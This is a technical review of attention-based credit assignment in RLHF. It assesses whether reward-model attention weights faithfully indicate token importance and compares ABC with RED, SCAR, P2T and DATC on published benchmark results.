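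The last test imposes one network's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights contain information about which words matter, the simpler network should perform better with them. The table shows the simpler network's F1 with four sets of weights.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
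| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

This is the result in the debate that most favours ABC, which also takes attention weights from one network and uses them to train another. The recurrent network's weights beat equal weights on every task, but the gain ranged from 0.012 on the film-review sentences to 0.349 on diabetes.

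The argument that an explanation need not be the only one doesn't help ABC much. Someone who wants to understand a classifier may be satisfied with one of several good explanations. But ABC turns the weights into per-token rewards, so if weights on "waste" and weights on "was" are equally good explanations, each word's reward depends on which set the reward model happened to learn.

The experiment with altered weights may also overstate the problem for reward models, because near 0 and 1 a classifier's probability barely moves even when the log-odds change a lot. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which is the scale of Bradley-Terry scores. If two answers' scores differ by 0.7, people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 67% of the time. A change in attention that barely affects a classifier's output could therefore change a reward model's score meaningfully.

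### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, after earlier layers have mixed the words together. This is an easier task than identifying the important words.

In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith trained classifiers with five or ten classes on reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Some had one attention layer over all the words in a document, while others had one over the words in each sentence and a second over the sentences. In each network, they set the largest weight in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and recomputed the prediction. They then repeated the test, removing a randomly chosen weight instead.

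Removing the most attended item nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the top weight was 0.4 larger than the random item's weight. In the recurrent networks with two attention layers, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents, although these networks usually attend to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, because any one of several sentences in a question about sport may be enough to identify the topic.

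One test removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. The test compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and with ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

Ranking by attention often changed the decision sooner than a random order, but ranking by gradient did much better. In every network that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often improved the ranking slightly. In a reward model's last layer, ignoring the final feed-forward network, the gradient of the score with respect to an attention weight is the token's projected value, so the product is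 that token's direct contribution through the head.

But when Serrano and Smith removed the mixing by passing separate word vectors straight to the attention layer, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results with separately processed words and suggests the same cause.

### Measuring importance directly

If the goal is to find the input words that mattered, there are methods designed for exactly that. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that researchers should use these saliency methods instead of attention. One of them, gradient × input, gives word $i$ the number

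$$\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the word's input vector and $f$ is the model's output. Another, occlusion, blanks out the word and records the change in $f$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between a blank input and the real one.

Saliency methods usually cover the whole path from the input words to the output, and they can give a word a negative score. Attention weights describe only one step on that path. Bastings and Filippova also point out that researchers often check attention by comparing it with gradients, and ask why they don't use the gradients in the first place.

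A partial defense of ABC is that it gets the weights with almost no extra computation. Gradient × input needs a backward pass through the reward model in addition to the forward pass that computes the score. Bastings and Filippova consider this extra computation small, and in RLHF it probably is, because the policy already needs one forward pass for every token it generates.

Saliency methods that blank out a word can create a text unlike any the model was trained on, so the output may change because the text is strange and not because the word was important. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge this and cite evidence that some saliency methods are unreliable. They also accept that attention could be a useful explanation for other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster.

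Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the difference between attention and saliency methods mathematically for a small classifier. It has one attention layer, and its output is a weighted sum of value vectors multiplied by a final set of weights $w$. With a single head, the output is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (w \cdot v_t)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$ and $v_t$ is its value vector. The gradient with respect to the token's input vector is

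$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\, W_v^\top w + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt d}\,\big(w \cdot (v_t - \bar v)\big)\, W_k^\top q$$

where $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, $q$ is the query, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The part before the plus sign is the effect of changing the token's value, and the rest is the effect of changing how much attention the token gets. Both are proportional to $\alpha_t$, which helps to explain why attention and gradients agree reasonably well in shallow networks. But the gradient also depends on $w$, so a token with a large weight can push the output down.

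They derived a similar formula for LIME, a popular method that replaces random sets of words with a marker for an unknown word, then fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. For long texts, the importance that LIME gives token $t$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\big[\alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t) - \alpha_t^{\varnothing}\,(w\cdot v_t^{\varnothing})\big]$$

where ∅ marks the weight and value that the unknown-word marker would have in the same position. If a token has a weight of 0.3 but the marker would have contributed just as much, its importance is zero. LIME therefore measures the difference between a token and a substitute, which is closer than attention is to what PPO needs.

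The formulas cover a single-layer network with no feed-forward sublayer or residual connections, so they don't apply directly to a reward model. Lopardo and colleagues also ran a small check on a six-layer classifier. For one film review, the correlation between the first layer's attention and LIME was −0.42, or 0.67 after they removed the signs. They interpreted this as a real but incomplete link between attention and LIME. ABC needs the signs because they determine whether it rewards or punishes each token.

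### Tests on large language models

The 2019 experiments used recurrent classifiers, mostly with one attention layer and at most two. More recent tests use transformers with dozens of layers.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In every layer and head, they ranked tokens by the attention each received from later tokens. They then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, which should make the model's predictions of the text much worse if the ranking is good. They also did this to the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little damage.

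One paper compared raw attention with three measures that also account for the value vectors, to increasing degrees. Raw attention did worst, and each addition improved the ranking. The best measure was the paper's own, which also accounts for whether a token's value vector points in the same direction as the layer's output.

This test probably favours their measure somewhat, because setting value vectors to zero removes exactly what their measure is meant to estimate. The comparison also has no random ranking, so it shows that raw attention was the worst of the four but not whether it was informative. They also left attention sinks in place during the removals, since deleting them disproportionately hurts the attention-based rankings. In ABC, sinks in the answer receive credit like any other token.

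Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran a test much closer to ABC on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model. They compared ways of ranking tokens, including by the last layer's attention from the last token, which is the signal ABC uses. They recorded the probability of the correct next token after replacing the top-ranked tokens with zero vectors, and again after replacing all the other tokens instead. The table shows the second result minus the first, combined over different numbers of top-ranked tokens, so higher is better.

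| Ranking | Completing facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Last-layer attention did far better than random and beat gradient × input on all three tasks. It roughly matched integrated gradients, which needs many passes through the model. This supports ABC and weakens the recommendation to prefer saliency methods, at least gradient-based ones on this model. The last layer's attention weights can evidently contain a lot of information about the input, even after 31 layers of mixing.

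However, the size of the advantage depends on the task. In reading comprehension, the answer usually comes from one phrase in the passage, and finding that phrase earns a high score. In a film review, the evidence is spread over many words. The measure of remaining probability was 79.68 after deleting the most attended words in the reviews, compared with 84.44 after deleting random words. Judging the quality of a whole answer is probably more like judging a review than finding a phrase.

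The test also measures only the order of the tokens, whereas ABC uses the amounts. If the true contributions of two tokens are 0.6 and 0.4, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 rank them perfectly but assign credit poorly. A measure called infidelity assesses the amounts. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the error when an explanation is used to predict how much the output changes under random changes to the input, so zero is a perfect score.

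### What carries over to a reward model

The finding that mixing weakens the link between attention and words should carry over to reward models, since their last layer receives vectors that all the earlier layers have mixed. How much the link weakens is uncertain. A recurrent network overwrites its memory as it reads, while a transformer adds to each token's existing vector, so more of the original word may survive in a transformer.

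The 2019 classifiers passed all their information through the final attention layer, so an item with a weight of zero there could affect the prediction only through the other items. In a reward model, information can reach the score without passing through the last layer's attention. In this respect, the early experiments tested attention under easier conditions than those in which ABC uses it.

The ranking of methods does not carry over reliably from one model to another. The gradient did better than attention in Serrano and Smith's recurrent networks, but gradient × input did worse than attention in the chat model. The experiments also used different gradients. Serrano and Smith took the gradient with respect to the attention weights, while gradient × input uses the gradient with respect to the input words.

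Reward model training doesn't force attention to be faithful, because the loss depends only on the scores. Two models with the same scores have the same loss even if their attention weights differ. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. This required a special training objective, but it shows that a network can make good predictions with misleading attention weights.

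### Dependence is not the same as a good choice

All of these tests ask whether the output depends on a token. PPO needs to know something else, which is whether the token was a better choice than the others the policy could have written. The dependence of the score on token $t$ is

$$D_t = r(\text{answer}) - r(\text{answer without token } t)$$

while the token's advantage is the change in the expected score when the policy writes it.

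Suppose again that the answer "Whales are mammals." scores 2, and that "Whales are fish." scores 0. After "Whales are", the policy picks "mammals" or "fish" equally often. After "Whales", it writes "are" 98% of the time, and its other continuations score 0.5 on average. The scores for answers with a word missing are also invented.

| Token | Score without it | Dependence | Expected score before the token | Expected score after it | Advantage |
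|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| mammals | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The score depends on "are" and "mammals" to a similar degree, because removing either one breaks the sentence. But "mammals" has 100 times the advantage, because the policy would almost always have written "are" anyway. If ABC's shares were perfectly faithful to the score's dependence on each word, "are" would get almost as much reward as "mammals".

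The score's dependence on a word, measured by deleting it, can be zero even though the choice of word mattered. Deleting "kindly" from an answer may leave the score unchanged, but replacing it with an insult could ruin the answer.

The critic can correct part of this. If "are" regularly gets a large share of the reward, the critic learns to predict that share, which is then subtracted, so the advantage of "are" ends up close to zero. The shares therefore don't have to equal the advantages, as long as they give more reward when the policy picks a better token than when it picks a worse one at the same point. Faithful weights help with this mainly by placing the reward close to the words that mattered, so that GAE's decay shrinks the signal less.

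Chan and colleagues' argument for ABC concerns how much the score depends on each token, because they assign more of the score to tokens that were more relevant to it. Even if the defenders of attention were entirely right in the 2019 debate, that would not settle how the policy's choice of each token affected the score. Of the methods above, LIME comes closest to answering that question, but it compares each word with an unknown-word marker that the policy would never write.

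### A test on the reward model itself

The obvious test is to change tokens in a few hundred of the policy's answers and compare each change in the score with ABC's share for that token. There are three useful ways to change a token:

- Hide it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this by blocking all attention to the token, which keeps the other tokens in their original positions. The change in the score measures dependence.
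- Replace it with other tokens that the policy considered likely at that point, and leave the rest of the answer alone. This produces more natural text than a gap does.
- Replace it and let the policy write the rest of the answer again, several times. The difference between the average scores estimates the token's advantage.

Hiding one token at a time misses redundancy. If an answer praises a film in two sentences and either one alone would earn a high score, hiding just one barely changes the score. The test should therefore also hide groups of tokens, such as the 5%, 10% and 20% with the largest shares.

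The arbitrary zero point of the scores doesn't affect the shares or the changes in the score, but a test of ABC's reward amounts would first have to subtract each prompt's average score.

The results would mean little without controls. Random shares are easy to beat, so a better control would be to shuffle each answer's own shares among its tokens, which keeps the same mix of large and small shares. Keeping the mix matters because the scale and density of the numbers can affect tests of faithfulness, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

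The most important control gives each position, such as the end marker or the halfway point, the average share at that position in other answers, so it uses no information about the words in the answer being tested. If ABC's shares predict the changes in the score no better than this control, a fixed schedule of credit by position could replace the attention weights. Equal shares and gradient × input would also be useful comparisons.

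If ABC's shares beat the position-only shares when tokens are hidden, but not when the policy rewrites the answer, the weights would identify words that the score depends on without showing which choices were good. If they won both comparisons, the case for attention would be much stronger than the training results alone can make it. Even then, a small gain might not justify the bias that ABC introduces into PPO.

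Hiding each token in turn in 200 answers of 500 tokens takes 100,000 passes through the reward model. Testing 50 randomly chosen tokens per answer reduces this to 10,000. Rewriting answers takes much more compute because the policy has to generate new text each time, but a smaller sample would be enough.

None of the studies in this debate used a reward model trained on human preferences, and it is unclear whether anyone has run this test on one. The example in *SCAR* comes close, but it covers only one film review, and its reward model is a sentiment classifier.

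## How attention credit performs in training against other methods

Three groups have trained language models with ABC and with ordinary PPO on the same tasks, and their results disagree. Chan and colleagues found that ABC did better than PPO on all three of their tasks. Li and colleagues, who proposed RED, found that ABC did worse on both of their datasets. The results in *SCAR* fall in between.

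### Chan and colleagues' three tasks

In the film-review task, GPT-2 writes reviews and a sentiment classifier scores them. In the summarisation task, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarises Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Chan and colleagues trained the reward model for this task, which also started as GPT-J, on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. In the dialogue task, which they call a proof of concept, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answers single requests from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. To fit the two larger policies on one GPU, they froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices.

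The table shows the average reward over the whole of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Terminal reward | Uniform spreading | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summarisation | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On film reviews, ABC won clearly and uniform spreading came last. On summarisation, the gap of 0.15 is small enough to be due to chance. On dialogue, ABC scored 0.77 above the terminal reward and uniform spreading scored 0.66 above it, so about 86% of ABC's gain didn't need attention weights. Chan and colleagues ran the film reviews task ten times but give no number of runs for the other two tasks, so it is unclear how much variation between runs the intervals for those two cover.

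A method's average score over training depends on how fast it learns as well as how good its final policy is. Suppose two methods both raise the score steadily from 2 to 10 and then stay there, one taking a quarter of the run and the other taking half. Their averages are 9 and 8, although their final policies are equally good. Chan and colleagues did not expect large differences in final performance, because they believed they had proved that ABC does not change the optimal policy. On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps, and then exceeded it.

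They varied the mixing weight β only on film reviews, again with ten seeds. Every β above 0.1 gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary PPO, and the reward was highest at β = 1. They warn that 1 may not be the best value on other tasks. The settings they list for the three tasks do not include β.

A policy can also raise its score by moving further from the reference model, so Chan and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence during training. ABC had a higher reward than ordinary PPO at almost every level of divergence. Ordinary PPO moved the policy too far from the reference model before the penalty pulled it back. A developer who stops training when the divergence passes a limit might stop such a run too soon.

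For the dialogue task, Chan and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model other than the reward model chooses between two answers to the same question. They report that its judgements have a rank correlation of 0.93 with human ones. It chose ABC's answers over ordinary PPO's 69.32% of the time, with an error of ±1.62 points. That is the error expected from sampling AlpacaEval's 805 questions once, so it probably leaves out variation between training runs.

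This is the best evidence for ABC, because the judge played no part in training. But Chan and colleagues did not run the same comparison against uniform spreading, which had achieved most of the gain in reward. They also did not report how long the answers were. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, and ABC can push a policy towards longer answers when scores are positive.

### RED, and ABC's losses to ordinary PPO

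RED gives each token the change it causes in the reward model's output. If $R(x, y_{\le t})$ is the output for prompt $x$ after token $t$ of the answer, the token's reward is

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Suppose the reward model's output is 0.5 after "Is a whale a fish?", rises to 1.8 after "No", stays there until the end marker, and then reaches 2. RED gives "No" 1.3, the end marker 0.2, and the tokens between them 0. If the policy instead writes "Yes" and the output falls to −0.2, "Yes" gets −0.7. RED can therefore punish one token and reward another in the same answer, which ABC can't do.

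RED uses a reward model's outputs for unfinished answers, which may mean little, but this affects RED less than it seems to. With γ = 1, a token's reward-to-go is the final score minus the reward model's output just before that token, so the earlier output works as a baseline, much like the critic's prediction. Starting RED with a critic that outputs zero gives the same first advantages as starting ordinary PPO with a critic copied from the reward model. RED's gains may therefore come partly from a better starting point for the critic.

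Li and colleagues showed 20 people ten answers each, along with RED's token rewards, and asked whether the rewards highlighted the most important words. The participants said yes for 97% of the answers. Li and colleagues did not show them ABC's rewards or random rewards for comparison.

They then trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA3-8B with the three methods on Nectar and TL;DR. The table shows the average reward on test prompts. The first column of numbers is the fine-tuned model's score before reinforcement learning.

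| Dataset and model | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |

ABC came last of the three methods in every row. On Nectar with LLaMA3, it finished slightly below the model it started from, and GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers 52.5% of the time and ABC's 28%. ABC also lost when Li and colleagues replaced PPO with RLOO, by 0.65 on Nectar and 0.005 on TL;DR. RLOO has no critic and compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

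GPT-4 ranked the LLaMA summaries differently from the reward model. It preferred ABC's summaries to the starting model's 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for ordinary PPO and 65.5% for RED. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which fits 200 judgements per comparison. If so, ABC's lead over PPO is about eight summaries and could be chance. With LLaMA3, ABC and RED both won 78.5% of the time and ordinary PPO won 79%.

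The win, tie and loss rates for ABC on Nectar with LLaMA add up to 90.5% rather than 100%, so at least one of them is wrong.

### SCAR, and a rerun of Chan and colleagues' code

*SCAR* divides the score using Shapley values. It splits an answer into spans and scores versions with some spans replaced by blanks. A span's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that span is filled in, taken over all orders of filling in the spans.

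Suppose an answer has two spans. The score counts as 0 with both blank, and it is 0.2 with only the first span, 1 with only the second, and 2 with both. The first span adds 0.2 if it goes in first and 1 if it goes in second, so its value is the average, 0.6. The second adds 1 or 1.8, so its value is 1.4. The two values always add up to the full score, and either could be negative.

The number of versions to score doubles with each extra span, so SCAR uses an approximation that groups neighbouring spans. It also uses longer spans for longer answers. A span is a single token in the short film reviews, a grammatical phrase in summaries, and a sentence in dialogue. SCAR assigns each span's reward to the span's last token.

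According to *SCAR*, Koo and colleagues proposed a related method in 2025. They estimate token rewards with interpretability methods and learn how to combine the estimates using Bayesian optimisation, a way to search over settings that take a lot of compute to test. This adds an outer loop around training, which SCAR avoids.

*SCAR* reuses Chan and colleagues' code for film reviews and dialogue. The original summarisation results were hard to reproduce, so for that task it uses Huang and colleagues' code, with a policy and a reward model of 1 billion parameters each. The table shows test rewards averaged over five seeds.

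| Task | Terminal reward | Uniform spreading | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summarisation | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

ABC scored below SCAR on all three tasks. On summarisation it appears to have scored 2.85, well above the score for spreading credit uniformly across tokens. The spreads of 0.00 may measure something other than the variation between runs, because five independent PPO runs rarely end with the same average to two decimal places.

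Language models also compared pairs of outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to ABC's 60.3% of the time and to ordinary PPO's 61.2% of the time. On dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses to ABC's 54.9% of the time and to ordinary PPO's 56.3% of the time.

SCAR beat ABC and ordinary PPO by almost the same margin, which suggests that the judges would have rated those two about equally. If we put the win rates into the Bradley-Terry formula, ABC should beat ordinary PPO about 51% of the time on both tasks. Chan and colleagues found that ABC won 69% of the time on dialogue, with the same policy, the same reward model and largely the same code. The judges may have differed, and an indirect estimate is weaker than a direct comparison, but an 18-point gap is hard to attribute to either.

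SCAR uses far more compute than ABC per training step. On summarisation, 1,000 steps of SCAR took 48 GPU hours when each token was a span and 7 GPU hours when the spans were phrases. With single-token spans, SCAR gained less reward per GPU hour than ABC. With phrases, it reached a higher reward than every baseline in the same time, although that comparison uses one run per method.

### Credit from the reward model's gradients

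Two methods from 2026 weight tokens using the reward model's gradients. Their experiments do not include ABC, but they help show whether it matters which tokens get the credit.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the fall in the reward when a padding token replaces it. They call their method P2T. Instead of one pass through the reward model per token, it estimates all the influences from a single backward pass:

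$$\mathcal I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's input vector and $e_\varnothing$ is the input vector of the padding token. They applied this to mathematics, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Each token gets the score of its step, plus a bonus of half that score times the token's share of the influence. They added the result to the advantage from GRPO, which is the same for every token in an answer.

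For one 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 48.0% with GRPO alone, 50.6% when every token also got the score of its step, and 53.8% with the attention bonus. Splitting the bonus equally among tokens would add almost nothing, because each token in a 100-token step would gain only 0.5% of the step's score. The 3.2-point gain from the bonus must therefore come from concentrating it on a few tokens. Wu and colleagues did not shuffle the shares among the tokens, so we can't tell from this experiment whether those tokens were the right ones.

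P2T ignores the sign of a token's influence, so every token's bonus has the same sign as the step's score, as in ABC. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that rewarded helpful tokens and punished harmful ones, but it reached only 52.6%. They suggest that the positive and negative terms in a step rarely balance. Non-negative shares may therefore hurt less than one would expect from the examples of mixed praise and blame, at least when every token also gets the full score of its step.

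Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, measure something closer to the value of the policy's choice. For each token, their method, DATC, estimates how the score would change if the policy made that token slightly more likely and the alternatives correspondingly less likely. If $d_t$ is this estimate and $A$ is the answer's advantage under GRPO, token $t$ gets

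$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and τ controls how concentrated the weights are. The average weight stays at 1, and in the main experiments no token can get more than 4. In a good answer, the policy reinforces most strongly the tokens that the reward model would like to see more often. In a bad answer, it suppresses most strongly the tokens that the reward model would like to see less often. This added between 5.7% and 9.1% to the GPU time, so a backward pass through the reward model is cheap enough that ABC's near-zero cost is only a small advantage.

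The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, trained on general instructions. The AlpacaEval column is the win rate against a fixed set of reference answers.

| Method | Reward | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.75 | 7.00% |
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.39% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.40% |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.21% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.57% |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.62% |

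The last row comes from moving each answer's weights to random tokens, which keeps the same mix of large and small weights. This removed the whole gain, so in this experiment the weights helped only when they were on the right tokens. The result is consistent with the view that spreading the signal matters most under PPO, because GRPO already spreads it to every token. It also shows that better placement can help a lot once every token gets the signal.

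RED did much worse than the GRPO baseline here, although Li and colleagues had found that it earned a higher test reward than ordinary PPO on Nectar and TL;DR. P2T only matched the baseline. ABC's losses in the RED experiments are therefore not unusual for a method run by a competing group.

### Why the results conflict

The results disagree partly because Chan and colleagues averaged the reward over training, while the other two groups measured it on test prompts afterwards. The dialogue experiments in *SCAR* used the same reward model as Chan and colleagues, so the numbers are on the same scale. Ordinary PPO averaged 5.78 during Chan and colleagues' training runs but scored 6.93 on the test prompts in *SCAR*, above ABC's training average of 6.55. ABC could therefore learn faster than ordinary PPO without ending up much better.

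The measure can't explain everything, because the two baselines also ranked differently in the two papers. Chan and colleagues found that uniform spreading did worse than the terminal reward on film reviews and better on dialogue. *SCAR* reports the opposite on both tasks, using code from the same source. Its film reviews were only 16 to 24 tokens long, and its batches held 128 answers, compared with 16 for Chan and colleagues. If settings like these can reverse the order of two simple baselines, a lead of similar size for ABC may not hold under different settings either.

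On Nectar, ABC scored 1.9 points lower than training with the terminal reward for LLaMA and 1.5 points lower for LLaMA3. Attention sitting almost entirely on the last few tokens would not explain these losses, because ABC would then have been close to the terminal reward and should have scored about the same. Something in the token rewards must have pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

The zero point of the scores may be one cause of ABC's failure on Nectar. Chan and colleagues' policies had average scores between 5 and 10 during training, so most token rewards were positive. On Nectar, LLaMA started at −1.845 and ended at −0.428 under ABC, so most token rewards were probably negative. Under ABC, negative scores encourage the policy to stop early and to leave attention on the tokens already written. But ABC also failed with LLaMA3, which started at 2.513, so the sign of the scores can't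 be the only cause.

Answer length may also matter. Li and colleagues report that answers in their experiments can exceed 1,000 tokens, while Chan and colleagues' longest film reviews had 160. Chan and colleagues' experiment with longer reviews suggests that ABC's advantage over the terminal reward should grow with length, but ABC did worst on Nectar. A longer answer has more full stops and commas that can draw attention weight, and more chances for later tokens to change the rewards of earlier ones.

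Tuning is harder to assess. Li and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.02, a tenth of Chan and colleagues' starting value, which gave their policies more freedom to follow a misleading reward. They list one mixing weight, β, for each dataset and model, with no separate value for ABC. On Nectar β is 1, the value at which the bias in ABC's advantages is largest. A smaller β might have brought ABC closer to ordinary PPO, but Li and colleagues may not have tried one.

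In each of these papers, the proposed method performs best. This can happen without bad faith, since people spend more time getting their own method to work than they spend on a baseline. Every comparison that includes ABC comes from either the group that invented it or a group with a rival method, so both its wins and its losses are weaker evidence than they would be from an independent group.

### The reward model as judge

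Most of the scores above come from the same reward model that supplied the training signal. They are a fair measure of how well each optimiser raises the reward, but poor evidence that the answers improved, because a better optimiser is also better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

The Bradley-Terry formula lets us check the two against each other, since a gap in scores implies a rate of preference. On Nectar with LLaMA, RED's average score was 3.9 points above ABC's, which implies that people should prefer RED's answers about 98% of the time. GPT-4 preferred RED 44.5% of the time and ABC 37.5%, with the rest tied, so RED won only 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. On TL;DR the gap in scores was 0.07, which implies 52%, and RED won 58%. (These implied rates are rough, because they use average scores instead of the scores of individual answers.)

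SCAR's summaries scored 2.75 points higher than ordinary PPO's, which implies that they would be preferred 94% of the time, but the judge preferred them 61% of the time. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B from its base version, DATC reached a reward of 11.80 and GRPO reached 4.55, but their AlpacaEval win rates were closer, at 12.58% and 9.73%.

Large gains in reward thus often turn into small gains with an outside judge. The same may be true of ABC's gain on film reviews, which only the sentiment classifier measured. A policy could score well on that classifier by repeating words like "wonderful", and Chan and colleagues report no outside evaluation of the reviews or the summaries. P2T's results are easier to trust in this respect because Wu and colleagues counted correct answers to mathematics problems.

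## Other ways of using attention to assign credit

The objections to ABC don't rule out using attention to assign credit. One could correct the weights first, or build the reward model so that its attention weights have a definite meaning. Other methods use the policy's attention instead of the reward model's.

### Correcting the weights

Raw weights mislead partly because they leave out the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes to measure a token's influence within a head by the length of the whole weighted vector:

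$$\|\alpha_j\, f(x_j)\|$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head would add if that weight were 1.

In the invented answer "No, obviously.", the full stop had a weight of 0.9 and a projected value of 0.01, while "obviously" had a weight of 0.1 and a projected value of −3. If both vectors lie along the direction $w$ that the score depends on, and $w$ has length 1, their lengths multiplied by their attention weights are 0.009 and 0.3. This correctly reduces the full stop's share from 90% to 3%. But a length has no sign, so "obviously" gets 97% of the score of 2, a reward of 1.94, even though it lowered the score. ABC gave it only 0.2. A token with a long vector perpendicular to $w$ also gets credit, even though it doesn't affect the score. The signed product of weight and projected value avoids both errors for about the same computation,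 roughly one extra matrix multiplication per token in the last layer.

Lengths in the last layer still miss whatever the earlier layers moved. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows the weights through the whole network. It averages each layer's weights over the heads into a matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

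$$R = \tilde W^{(L)}\,\tilde W^{(L-1)}\cdots \tilde W^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde W^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12\big(W^{(\ell)} + I\big)$$

The last row of $R$ gives each token's share. Suppose a model has two layers, and "No" attends only to itself in both. The last position puts 0.8 of its attention on "No" in the first layer and 0.1 in the second, with the rest on itself. The last layer alone gives "No" a share of 0.1. Rollout gives it 0.43, which is 0.05 directly from the second layer plus 0.95 × 0.4 through what the last position copied from "No" in the first layer.

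Rollout's multiplication takes little compute if it starts from the last position and works backwards, but it needs the attention weights of every position in every layer. For 8,000 tokens and 32 layers, that is about a billion numbers after averaging over the heads, whereas ABC needs one row per head. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and its shares are never negative. A variant called attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token to the last position. It is much slower because each token needs its own optimisation.

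A different remedy is to measure which heads deserve trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give every head in every layer its own coefficient. The method, AT2, scores an earlier token $j$ by

$$\tau_j = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\alpha^{(\ell h)}_j$$

where $\alpha^{(\ell h)}_j$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ puts on the token while the model writes the text to be explained, averaged over that text. To fit the coefficients θ, they took 2,000 examples and hid a random half or so of the earlier tokens 32 times in each. They then chose the θ whose scores best predicted how probable the model's text remained. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, once per model. Afterwards, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

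Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 matched methods that run at least 32 deletions for every new text, and beat a gradient method. Averaging the attention weights over all heads worked poorly on one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. In a passage about an American football game, one head in layer 19 attended to the distances that the question asked about, while two other heads attended to unrelated parts. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

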